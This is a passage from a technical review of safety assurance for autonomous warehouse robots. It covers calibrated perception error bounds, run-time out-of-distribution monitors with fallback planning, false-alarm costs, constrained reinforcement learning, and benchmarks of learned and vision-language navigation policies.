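The guarantee also requires far more data when the risk is small. Its error allowance includes the term √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*M*)), where *M* is the number of independent trials and 1 − *δ* is the confidence. At 95% confidence, reducing this term to 1% takes about 15,000 trials, and reducing it to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion. Another term, for the complexity of the network, adds to the allowance.

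*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds errors in classifying objects. The robot builds a grid map and estimates, for each cell, the probability that it holds a person, a car, a truck, a tree or nothing. It has to stay at least 4 m from people but only 0.5 m from trees, so mistaking a person for a tree is dangerous even if the robot knows exactly where the person is.

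The method scores each calibration environment by the largest value of one minus the probability given to the true label, over all observed cells, times and routes. Ranking these scores gives a threshold, and each cell of a new map keeps every label whose probability passes it. The planner uses the largest clearance that any of those labels requires. In one test, a person stood partly hidden by trees, and the map's most likely label was "tree". The calibrated set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot stayed 4 m away. If the remaining labels block every route, the robot explores to rule some of them out.

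Calibration used 50 environments, and testing used 61 new ones. "Labels correct" means the true label of every observed cell remained in that cell's label set throughout the run.

| Planner | Target | Labels correct | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Sets that trust the map's own probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
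| Most likely label only | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The calibrated robot travelled about 50% farther than the one that used only the most likely label. At the 95% setting, its labels fell slightly short of the target, which Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute to the limited number of calibration environments, routes and tests. They also drove a real robot at a 99% setting with the same calibration data, although the rank rule can support no more than 98% with 50 environments.

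The approaches differ most in what the designer has to assume:

| Approach | What it promises | Main assumptions | If the planner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | The robot never leaves the safe set | An error bound that holds in every state | Valid wherever the bound holds |
| Dixit and colleagues | No collision in a chosen share of new rooms | Static obstacles, and new rooms like the calibration rooms | Valid, if the 2,000 viewpoints represent all others |
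| Sundarsingh and colleagues | A safe mission in a chosen share of new environments | Static surroundings, known robot position, all-round sensor, and a reading from every occupied cell in range | Valid in theory, but they sampled only ten routes per environment |
| Du and colleagues | Good average coverage of obstacle points | Independent trials, all driven by one fixed controller | Needs new trials |

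The guarantee requires a reading from every occupied cell, which is a serious limitation. If the sensor returns nothing from a glass door or a dark trouser leg, the semantic map marks the cell as free, and the guarantee does not cover the mistake.

All three statistical methods also need new conditions to resemble the old ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this by keeping the original calibration while varying the number and position of the trees and simulating dusk and dawn. At a 90% target, the share of runs with correct labels fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, mostly because of the trees. The share of safe missions fell less, from 96.7% to 93.4%, because the wrong labels were often far from the robot's path. Rearranging a warehouse's racks for the Christmas season would change the robot's surroundings similarly, but the calibrated bound would stay the same.

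## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

An error bound calibrated beforehand may no longer hold if a warehouse changes its lamps, wraps its pallets in reflective film or rebuilds an aisle. Inputs unlike the training or calibration data are called out-of-distribution. A run-time monitor checks for such inputs, or for other signs of trouble, while the robot drives. If it detects a problem, it triggers a fallback, which usually stops the robot.

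Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish several kinds of change in a robot's operating conditions. New lighting changes the images but not the correct outputs. A rebuilt aisle may change how often people appear at a corner. Worn actuators change how the robot responds to a command. These changes tend to last, so a robot may face bad light for a whole work shift, and its errors don't average out.

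In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone showed how quickly this can cause a failure. They simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, using a network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings. In one set of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds. The network's position estimates immediately became less accurate, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

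### Signs of an unfamiliar input

The most direct signal of unfamiliar conditions is distance from familiar data. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot carries out its task in normal conditions while software stores a numerical summary of each camera image. On later runs, the software finds the stored summary closest to the current one and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Other monitors use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

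*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) uses the navigation network itself to detect unfamiliar images. Training pushes the network's summary of each image towards a standard bell curve, while rewarding it for keeping the information needed to choose the right motion. Unfamiliar images tend to produce summaries far from the curve. In one test image, this monitor responded to a closed door, while a monitor trained on images alone responded to the texture of the floor.

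Wang and colleagues set the threshold with a form of conformal prediction. They average the scores from normal drives at each time step, then measure the furthest that each drive's score rises above that average. A margin that covers 95% of the drives should give a false alarm in about one normal drive in 20. A monitor like this misses dangers that look ordinary, such as a rack with a worker hidden behind it.

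Disagreement within an ensemble is another sign of unfamiliar conditions. Several separately trained networks receive the same image, and the monitor measures the spread of their answers. If four networks place a pallet 2 m away and a fifth places it 3.4 m away, the image may be unfamiliar. Engineers can set the threshold just above the spread they see in normal driving. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks with similar training often make the same mistake, and the monitor then detects no disagreement. Wang and colleagues add that ensembles often need too much computation for a robot's onboard computer.

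A monitor can also check whether sensors agree with each other, or whether one sensor's output makes sense over time. Suppose reflective film makes a pallet vanish from the laser scan while the camera still detects it. The monitor compares the two distances and raises an alarm if they differ by more than normal noise explains. Sinha and colleagues (2023) point out that estimates are never exactly right, so the designer must first decide how large an error counts as a fault. Comparing sensors misses errors that both share, and checking one sensor over time misses errors that stay steady from frame to frame.

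A monitor can also check a learned controller's commands. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel that checks for erratic behaviour, such as plans that conflict from one moment to the next. This check would not catch a controller that steers steadily towards a worker, because its plans would be consistent.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

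A novelty score does not measure an error's effect on the plan. Sinha and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone, for which failing to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away matters much less than failing to detect a nearby tree. Likewise, reflective film on a pallet at the far end of the aisle may produce a very unusual image without affecting any decision the warehouse robot has to make.

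Some monitors therefore try to predict task failure directly. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on images from successful and failed runs of robot arms. It labels every image from a successful run 0, while labels in a failed run rise steadily from 0 to 1, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A second network takes the current image and the controller's proposed action, and estimates the risk after that action. Thresholds are set using successful runs held out from training. When the proposed actions were replaced with actions from other runs of the same task, the second network's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so it was using the action in its estimates.

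Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need no examples of failure. They fit a simple linear formula that reads, from the controller's internal activations, how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this with the time normally left:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the elapsed time and *T* is the average duration of a successful run. If a trip normally takes 40 seconds, half the trip should remain after 20 seconds. A reading of 80% remaining at that point gives a score of 0.3, which may exceed the threshold.

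Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this monitor with others on simulated robot-arm tasks. The scores below give the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run worse than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image (two monitors) | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Inconsistent actions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
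| Uncertainty about the next action | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on failed runs (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Estimated progress | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The novelty monitors did much worse on new tasks, probably because everything in a new task looks unusual, whether or not the controller can cope with it. Failure predictors also do poorly on some tasks. On a real arm, the progress monitor averaged 0.78 over six tasks but scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, where a spill takes up little of the image and can happen even when the arm moves normally.

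A progress monitor would also work poorly for collision avoidance. It raises an alarm only when the robot falls behind schedule, so it could flag a robot waiting for a worker to pass but not one driving into a worker at full speed.

### Keeping a way out open

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something safe. Sinha and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier designs for assuming that a safe fallback always exists. Their example is a drone that loses its vision above a busy road, where landing immediately would create a new hazard.

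They first define a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without its learned perception. For the warehouse robot, this could mean standing still outside the crossing. The planner then repeats four steps:

1. It computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command.
2. It checks that the fallback ends in the recovery set, using only sensors that don't depend on the network, for every position error and disturbance within set limits.
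3. The robot carries out the shared first command.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the fallback. Otherwise, the planner starts again from the new position.

The fallback is therefore the one computed when the position estimate was last good. In simulation, the drone slowed before the road and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it had found a route to one on the far side. With a planner that computed its fallback only after the fault, the drone crash-landed on the road.

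The warehouse robot needs 1.6 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so when it is that far from the crossing, it must either start braking or already have a plan for reaching the far side without its camera. If the crossing is 3 m wide and the robot is 1 m long, it has to drive another 5.6 m to clear the crossing, which takes 3.7 seconds. If only the camera can detect a worker approaching from the side, the robot has no such plan and should slow down.

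All this depends on the monitor detecting the fault in time. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues collect runs in which perception fails and record the novelty score at the first moment of each failure. With 40 such scores and a chosen miss rate *δ* of 10%, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the fifth-lowest of them. For *m* failures, the probability of missing a new one is at most:

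*δ* + 1/(*m* + 1) + *D*

*D* measures how much the new failures differ from those in the calibration runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they come from the same distribution, *D* is 0 and the bound in this example is 12.4%. As with the perception bounds, guaranteeing a smaller risk requires more data. A useful monitor with a guaranteed miss rate of 5% needs at least 20 recorded failures.

If the calibration runs included dim lighting but no reflective film, *D* may be large, and nobody can calculate it in advance. So the monitor's guarantee can fail for the same reason as the perception bound it protects.

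Sinha and colleagues calibrated the aircraft's monitor on 100 runs with varied weather and tested it on 900 more. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the stops prevented a failure. This measure is more useful than the share of unusual images detected because it counts only alarms that prevented a failure. The aircraft could not resume normal driving after an alarm, which would be a serious drawback in a warehouse.

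Newer systems choose the fallback while the robot is running. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes one called FORTRESS that uses large pretrained models to generate fallbacks and accepts those that avoid known failure states. This is more flexible than a fixed stop but offers less protection against unrecorded kinds of failure.

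### What recent monitors have prevented

A monitor may raise alarms early simply because it raises too many. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, a monitor of action uncertainty raised its alarm 16% of the way through a failed run, on average. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm, was 53%, while random guessing would score 50%. Over four simulated settings, the ReAP monitor averaged 80% and raised its alarms about 41% of the way through. On three real robot-arm tasks, its balanced accuracy was 71% to 90%. The researchers recorded the alarms in the real tests without acting on them, so it is unknown how many failures ReAP would have prevented.

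*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) monitored a real two-armed work cell packing reels at Siemens and started a prepared recovery routine whenever it detected a failure. It detected 15 of 18 failures, and the routine corrected 13 of those. There were no false recoveries in 40 trials, though the true rate could be as high as 9% of trials (95% confidence).

Wang and colleagues tested navigation on a four-legged robot that responded to an alarm by retracing its recent movements or turning away from the part of the image that had caused the alarm. When an obstacle suddenly appeared close by, the robot detected the problem in 18 of 20 trials and recovered in 17. A version that chose its recovery movements at random recovered in 11. The cameras covered 140 degrees, so a robot retracing its path could back into a worker who had stepped behind it.

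| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | 64% | 5% of successful runs | Alarm 60% of the way through, on average |
| Ajith and colleagues | Real work cell | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials | 0.18–0.20 s to compute |
| Wang and colleagues | Real robot, sudden obstacles | 18 of 20 | Measured separately, on recorded drives | 2.2 s from alarm to recovery |

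These detection rates are far too low for a monitor to replace the certified safety layer. The delays also matter more for a moving vehicle than for an arm packing reels, because the warehouse robot travels 0.3 m in 0.2 seconds. Monitors that sample the controller's output repeatedly can be slower. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the controller alone took 67 milliseconds, and adding one such monitor raised the total to 224 milliseconds. ReAP's action check added only 14 milliseconds.

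How early an alarm must come depends on the fallback. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing controller. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. Under the hardest pushes, it predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to soften a fall, but the warehouse robot needs 1.8 seconds to stop. With 0.58 seconds' warning, it would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s on impact.

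### What false alarms cost

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be unworkable for a monitor that makes ten decisions a second:

| False-alarm rate per decision | Average driving time between false stops |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.7 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 288,000 | 8 hours |

If a robot makes ten decisions per second and has one false alarm per 1,000 decisions, it stops 36 times per hour of driving. If each stop lasts ten seconds, the robot loses about 9% of its working time. If a worker has to restart it each time, which might take two minutes, the robot spends more time waiting than driving.

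The 6% in the first row comes from *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025), which reports a test on data from a mobile robot. A monitor set to detect 95% of unfamiliar data wrongly flagged 6% of normal data. If only one reading in 1,000 were truly unfamiliar, this monitor would raise more than 60 false alarms for every correct one. Staff would soon start ignoring the alarms or ask for a higher threshold.

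Designers can require several alarms in a row before the robot stops. But false alarms, like misses, often come in runs, so a reflection that causes one will probably cause the next two. Waiting for the third alarm also takes 0.2 seconds, which adds 0.3 m to the stopping distance.

A milder response, such as slowing down, may work better. If the robot halves its speed for four seconds, it loses two seconds, so even with a false alarm every 100 seconds it would lose about 2% of its time. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance if the alarm is real.

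### Asking a person for help

Some problems are ones the robot cannot fix itself. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the robot asked for help if repeated recovery attempts had not ended the alarm. When its cameras went black, it correctly asked for help in all 20 trials, after five seconds. In dead ends, it did so in 19 of 20 trials, after about 11 seconds.

Before relying on a human for help, a robot has to reach a state in which it can safely wait, because the person may be busy, may not understand the situation, or may respond too late. In 2023, Sinha and colleagues listed handing control to a human among the fallbacks that designers wrongly assume are always safe.

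The number of requests matters too. If each of 100 robots requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, one remote operator is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Requests can also arrive together, for example when the lights fail in one hall and every robot there stops and requests help.

When a robot calls for help, a worker sometimes has to go onto the floor. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that warehouses often send workers to clear dropped packages or broken machines and shut down the robots meanwhile, which reduces productivity. A monitor with many false alarms would therefore put more people in the aisles, and they would be exposed to robot traffic if the site kept the other robots running to save time.

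### When stopping creates a hazard

A stopped robot can still endanger people if it stands in the wrong place. At the crossing, it may block a forklift's path, which is the hazard that Mitsch and colleagues' passive friendly safety addresses. In front of an emergency exit, it could trap people during a fire. Smoke or a power cut would make the camera images unfamiliar, so a simple monitor might stop the whole fleet just as people need to leave.

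Designers can reduce this risk by excluding crossings, exits and vehicle lanes from the recovery set. The planner then sends the robot into such an area only if it has a fallback that takes the robot out again. The certified safety layer can still stop the robot there if someone steps in front of it, so staff also need a quick way to move a stopped robot by hand.

Engineers can test these arrangements by causing faults on purpose. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often a robot's fallback succeeds after such a fault and how long it takes. In a warehouse, the test should count a stop in front of an exit as a failure, even if the robot touched nobody.

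## Learned policies and language models that decide how to move

How often a robot needs its filter or fallback depends on the controller that proposes the commands. In most industrial robots, that controller is a hand-written planner. Researchers have increasingly replaced it with a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into a speed and a turning rate.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

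Reinforcement learning trains such a network by trial and error, nearly always in simulation. The network receives an observation, outputs a command and gets a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour commands that lead to a high total reward. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, used a typical arrangement. Their network takes a laser scan and the relative position of the goal, and the reward at each step is:

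*r* = 20 · [goal reached] + (*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) − 4 · [collision]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *d* is the distance to the goal. The middle term rewards every metre of progress, and training failed without it. The network could learn without the collision penalty, although a moderate penalty sped up training and improved the final result.

These numbers do not limit how often the robot collides. If a collision ends the run and we ignore the progress term, a policy that reaches the goal in one run out of five and crashes in the other four scores 0.8 on average. A robot that never moves scores zero, so training favours the policy that crashes. A larger collision penalty would favour more cautious policies, as it does for a POMDP planner. But training only approximates the best policy for the simulated layouts, so even a huge penalty does not guarantee safety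 in a new warehouse.

Penalties can still be useful. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) cites work in which penalties steered policies towards safer behaviour and avoided the difficulties of constrained training. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that a robot always meets, those it meets with a chosen probability, and those its design only encourages. They put penalties in the last and weakest group, together with limits on expected cost.

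### Limiting the average

Constrained training applies a limit on expected harm, like the one available to POMDP planners, while the network learns. Each step has a cost, for instance 1 whenever the robot is too close to a person, and the average total cost per run has to stay within a budget *d*. A common method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, trains the policy to maximise:

*J*_R − *λ*(*J*_C − *d*)

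Here *J*_R is the average reward per run and *J*_C the average cost. The software raises the weight *λ* when the average cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer therefore sets the budget, and the software searches for the matching weight. If a run costs 1 when it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the average cost equals the probability of failure, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains.

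That probability is an average over the training layouts. Suppose the budget is one collision per 100 runs, and one run in 200 takes place in a warehouse whose racks stand unusually close to the crossing. A policy that crashes on all of those runs and no others has a collision rate of 0.5%, half the budget. The software then lowers *λ*, which gives even less weight to avoiding collisions, although a customer whose warehouse has that layout would get a robot that crashes on every run.

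Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. In their example, a policy has a cost of zero in 90 runs and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth averages 100.

They evaluated five standard constrained algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each trained policy 100 times. Costs in the worst tenth of runs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, and most policies also exceeded it on average. On the one task that all five attempted, the three algorithms with the highest rewards had average costs of 47 to 52. A fourth algorithm averaged 19, but it earned little reward and its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

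One remedy is to constrain the worst runs directly, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints among dense hazards, but the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within budget. Similar constraints worked for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the method needs a task in which safe runs are common and earn a high reward.

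A limit on the worst tenth of runs can also miss failures in a rare layout. If each run counts only as a failure or a success, keeping the failure rate in that tenth below 1% is the same as keeping the overall rate below 0.1%. A policy that always crashes in one layout in 2,000 would pass.

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the largest cost at any moment of a run, because one severe violation can be catastrophic even if the total cost is small. With limits on average cost, adjusting *λ* in the Lagrangian method can in theory recover the best achievable reward, but they show that a gap may remain with limits on peak cost.

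### The 2022 benchmark

Xu and colleagues built their benchmark around four needs: acting under uncertainty, staying safe, learning from limited data, and generalising to new places. It has 500 simulated obstacle courses, each with a 10-metre path for a small wheeled robot. Nothing moves in 300 of the courses, and small boxes move at random in another 100. In the remaining 100, two walls slide in opposite directions, so the robot must decide whether to pass or wait. The researchers kept 50 courses of each type for testing.

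| Need | Technique | Success on test courses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Memory of the last four observations | 82%, against 67% without memory (moving walls) |
| Safety | Lagrangian training | 74%, against 65% without it (static) |
| Limited data | A learned model of how the robot and its surroundings change | At best 48%, against 58% without it, after 500,000 training steps (static) |
| Generalisation | 250 training courses instead of 5 | 74%, against 43% (static) |

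The dynamic window approach, a classical planner, completed 82% of the static courses, more than any learned policy. But it averaged 35.6 seconds per successful run, compared with 8.6 seconds for the Lagrangian policy. No learned policy mastered all of its training courses, although every course was solvable.

In nine runs with a real robot, the policy trained on 250 courses succeeded every time and the classical planner succeeded eight times. A policy with the same design but trained on only 50 courses succeeded twice. Nine runs is a small sample, but the difference suggests that varied training mattered more than the simulated scores implied.

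Learned policies have improved since. *FlashNav* (2026) reports a 94.0% success rate for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, much higher than that of the dynamic window approach in the same test.

### A learned policy on an industrial robot

*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by the robot maker Idealworks and the chip maker NVIDIA, compares a learned policy called COMPASS with Idealworks' own navigation software on a real warehouse robot. The Idealworks software, already in commercial use, relies on laser scanners and a map, while COMPASS uses one colour camera and no map. COMPASS's developers first trained a network to imitate a conventional planner, then used reinforcement learning to train a second network that corrects the first one's commands.

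Each controller made about 30 runs per task. Protective stops are those triggered by the robot's safety laser scanner.

| Task | Success, Idealworks software | Success, best learned policy | Stops per run, Idealworks software | Stops per run, best learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Narrow aisle | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Parked robots and dollies | 100% | 83.3% | 0 | 4.41 |
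| Robots crossing the path | 100% | 83.3% | 0.94 | 1.29 |

The learned policy's average success rate of 91.7% is impressive for a single camera, but the number of safety stops is a concern. Among parked obstacles, a successful run took about 35 seconds, and the scanner intervened more than four times per run on average. ISO/IEC's level C covers this influence of a planner on how often the safety layer must act. The learned policy also averaged 0.24 collisions per run on that task, while the Idealworks software had none on any task. This collision rate is hard to reconcile with the policy's 83.3% success rate, because a collision was supposed to end the run as a failure.

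Success depended heavily on training for the particular building. A version that had never trained on the site succeeded in 6.7% of runs among parked obstacles. Two others trained in a simulated copy of the building, one with added photorealistic versions of the images. They scored almost the same in simulation, 72% and 71%, but 54.8% and 83.3% on the real floor. Abi Hana and colleagues list meeting ISO 3691-4 among the steps remaining before production use.

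### Unfamiliar warehouses and general-purpose models

In *IndustryNav*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts to test how well policies transfer between sites. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached its goal in 66.7% of tasks on new routes through warehouses it had trained in, but in 41.7% when the researchers left those warehouses out of its training.

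Li and colleagues also used general-purpose vision-language models to control the robot, without training them for the task. The model receives a camera image, the coordinates of the robot and its goal, and a record of its last five steps. It then chooses whether to move 1.5 m forward, turn 45 degrees or stop.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Forward moves blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A* planner with a full map | 100% | 5.6% |
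| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 59.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 51.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 19.8% | 46.6% |

A move counts as blocked, a sign of collision, if it covers less than 95% of the commanded distance. The two best language models had fewer blocked moves than the trained policy. GPT-6-Astra reached the goal more than twice as often as GPT-5.6-Sol, so these figures may soon be out of date. Still, a robot that commits to moving 1.5 m before taking its next image cannot respond to a worker who steps into its path during that move.

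General-purpose navigation models, which learn from recordings of many robots, fall between these two approaches. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, tested five of them on real robots without further training. In a straight corridor less than 4 m long, GNM and ViNT completed all three runs without contact, NaviBridger collided in two, and NoMaD and CrossFormer collided in all three. Four of the models also drove a 28 m office loop ten times each. ViNT collided once, NoMaD twice, GNM five times and NaviBridger nine times. The researchers blame the models' lack of explicit geometry and the shortage of collisions and recoveries in the recordings.

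Several newer models do better, though not well enough to drive a heavy cart unprotected:

- *NavWAM* (2026) reached the goal in 19 of 24 real runs, and two of its five failures were collisions or safety stops by the operator. A rival, OmniVLA, failed ten times on the same routes, seven of them for those reasons.
- *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) reports 60% success in real-world trials, against 53% and 49% for two other models, counting every operator takeover as a failure.
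- *VbotNav-0* (2026) succeeded in 55% of 258 test runs, and earlier models in 8.5% to 17.8%. In 39% of its runs, the failure involved ground that the robot could not cross.
- *Astra* (2025), a navigation system unrelated to the GPT model, completed 84.2% of missions in one kind of site and 99.1% in another. It ran on its developer's own robots, with a fallback for path planning.

Test conditions vary widely. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) reports strong performance in 110 real test cases, all within a 5 m by 5 m space.

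A run can also count as a success even if the robot hits things. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six systems that follow written directions through simulated homes and found collisions in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs. The usual simulator setting lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. When Pham and colleagues made obstacles block the robot instead, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. A simple filter that rejected risky forward steps recovered some of that loss.

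### Memory in place of a belief

Most of these policies have no explicit belief. If the robot sees a worker walking towards the corner and a rack then hides the worker, a policy that uses only the latest image has no sign that anyone is there. Some networks therefore keep a memory *m*, a list of numbers that they update after each observation *o*:

*m*ₜ = *F*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Bayes' rule has the same form, because it also combines the previous summary with the newest observation. In principle, a large enough memory can hold everything in the belief that matters for the next command. Training determines what *F* keeps, and none of the numbers has to be a probability.

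Memory of past observations helped in Xu and colleagues' moving-wall courses, where a robot has to judge which way the walls are moving. It helped little in static courses, and too much of it lowered success. Doubling the history from four observations to eight cut one network's success rate from 68% to 46%, perhaps because irrelevant details made a general rule harder to learn.

With an explicit belief, an engineer can read that the chance of a hidden worker is 1.2%, compare it with the 0.5% limit, and recalculate it for a worse detector. The engineer can't do any of this with a learned policy's memory of several hundred unlabelled numbers. The engineer could train a second network to extract "worker behind the rack" from the memory. Success would show that the memory contains the information, but not that the policy uses it when choosing a speed.

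The policy's scores for its possible actions are a poor measure of collision risk. A policy that never encountered a hidden worker in training may give "forward" a score of 99% at every blind corner. Pham and colleagues found that depth readings and the record of recent blocked moves predicted a collision within the next three moves better than such scores did. They examined only the policies' outputs, so the networks' internal activations may contain more information about the risk.

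### A vision-language model as a judge of context

To a laser scanner, a wet floor is clear floor, and the space between two traffic cones is a gap to drive through. A vision-language model can often recognise what such things mean. CORE, which Ravichandran and colleagues published in February 2026, uses one to write safety rules while the robot drives, so nobody has to supply a map or a list of hazards. It works in four steps:

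1. The model receives a camera image and general instructions. It writes a short justification and then names safe and unsafe regions with four operators. ON marks a surface meant for travel, NEAR a solid object, AROUND the vicinity of a hazard or person, and BETWEEN an area closed off by a row of objects. A wet floor becomes AROUND(wet_floor_sign), and a coned-off area becomes BETWEEN(cone).
2. A segmentation network finds the pixels of each named object. The software widens the outline for AROUND and fills the space between the objects for BETWEEN. Where regions overlap, unsafe overrides safe.
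3. Depth readings place these pixels on a floor grid with 20 cm cells. A cell belongs to the safe set if at least half of its readings are safe.
4. The distance to the edge of the safe set becomes the function *h* of a safety filter, which corrects the planner's commands.

The software widens an outline by a fixed number of pixels, so the real margin grows with distance. With the camera on the real robot, the margin is roughly 18 cm on each side of a sign 4 m away and 32 cm at 7 m. A site that requires a one-metre margin would have to define it on the floor grid instead.

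In simulation, the researchers set goals that led the planner into hazards such as a coned-off area, the space around a working forklift, or a wet floor. Each method had 30 such runs:

| Source of the safety rules | Hazards avoided |
|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% |
| CORE | 93.3% |
| Language model writing rules before the drive, without images | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% |

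The target was to avoid undetected hazards in at least 90% of trajectories. CORE's 93.3% comes from 28 of 30 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99% (95% confidence). This is consistent with the target but does not confirm that CORE meets it. On a real four-legged robot, CORE avoided the hazard in 13 of 15 runs, or 86.6%. Most of the real-world failures came from missing or misplacing objects in the second and third steps. The 90% calculation does not cover these errors because the researchers calibrated it only on the language model's answers.

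The calculation also assumes that the model names unsafe regions correctly 75% of the time. The researchers chose this as a cautious figure because the model was correct in 85% of cases on 100 images from their own test scenes. They also assumed that the model gets three independent looks, of about three seconds each, while the robot covers 4 m at no more than 0.35 m/s. The model would then miss a hazard in all three looks with a probability of 0.25³, or 1.6%, and the 90% figure also allows for hazards detected late. But the model's measured response time averaged 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two complete looks and raises the probability of missing the hazard in every look to 6.3%.

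The weakest assumption is that the model's errors are independent. In one failed run, the model listed a trash can and a table but missed a wet floor sign in plain view, and it could easily make the same mistake on a second, similar image. The main text describes reserving a third of the allowed risk for scenes that the model cannot judge, but the calculation in the appendix omits this reserve. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that if the model always fails in a quarter of scenes, the guarantee falls to 75%.

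At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot covers 4 m in 2.7 seconds, before the model produces a single output. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but identified only 67% of unsafe regions. For now, a warehouse could use such a model to mark spills and closed areas for slow-moving robots, but detecting people would require something much faster.

### One network or several modules

CORE's separate stages let its developers trace each failure to the language model, the mapping or the filter, and they traced none to the filter. A company with a modular system can also test the detector on labelled images, prove properties of the filter, and replace one part without retraining the rest. *VAMOS* (2025) describes modular navigation as the established standard in complex real-world systems because it is reliable and interpretable. COMPASS, by contrast, does not show the locations of the obstacles it reacts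 to, which Abi Hana and colleagues consider a problem for debugging and safety assessment.

The first argument for training one network end to end is that separate modules discard useful information. An engineer decides in advance what the detector passes to the planner. If that is a grid of occupied cells, the planner cannot take into account that one cell holds a worker who is looking at a phone and moving towards the aisle. *CompassNav* (2025) adds that errors spread between modules, as when drift in the position estimate corrupts the map. Abi Hana and colleagues stress that modular systems are expensive because engineers must retune clearances, speed limits and cost weights for each new robot shape and site. With end-to-end training, driving performance determines which information the network keeps, and adapting it to a new robot mostly requires data.

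The guarantee for each module depends on assumptions about its inputs. A neighbouring module can break those assumptions, as in closed-loop distribution shift, so engineers still have to test the complete robot. But they can write the assumptions down and monitor them, which is much harder inside a single network.

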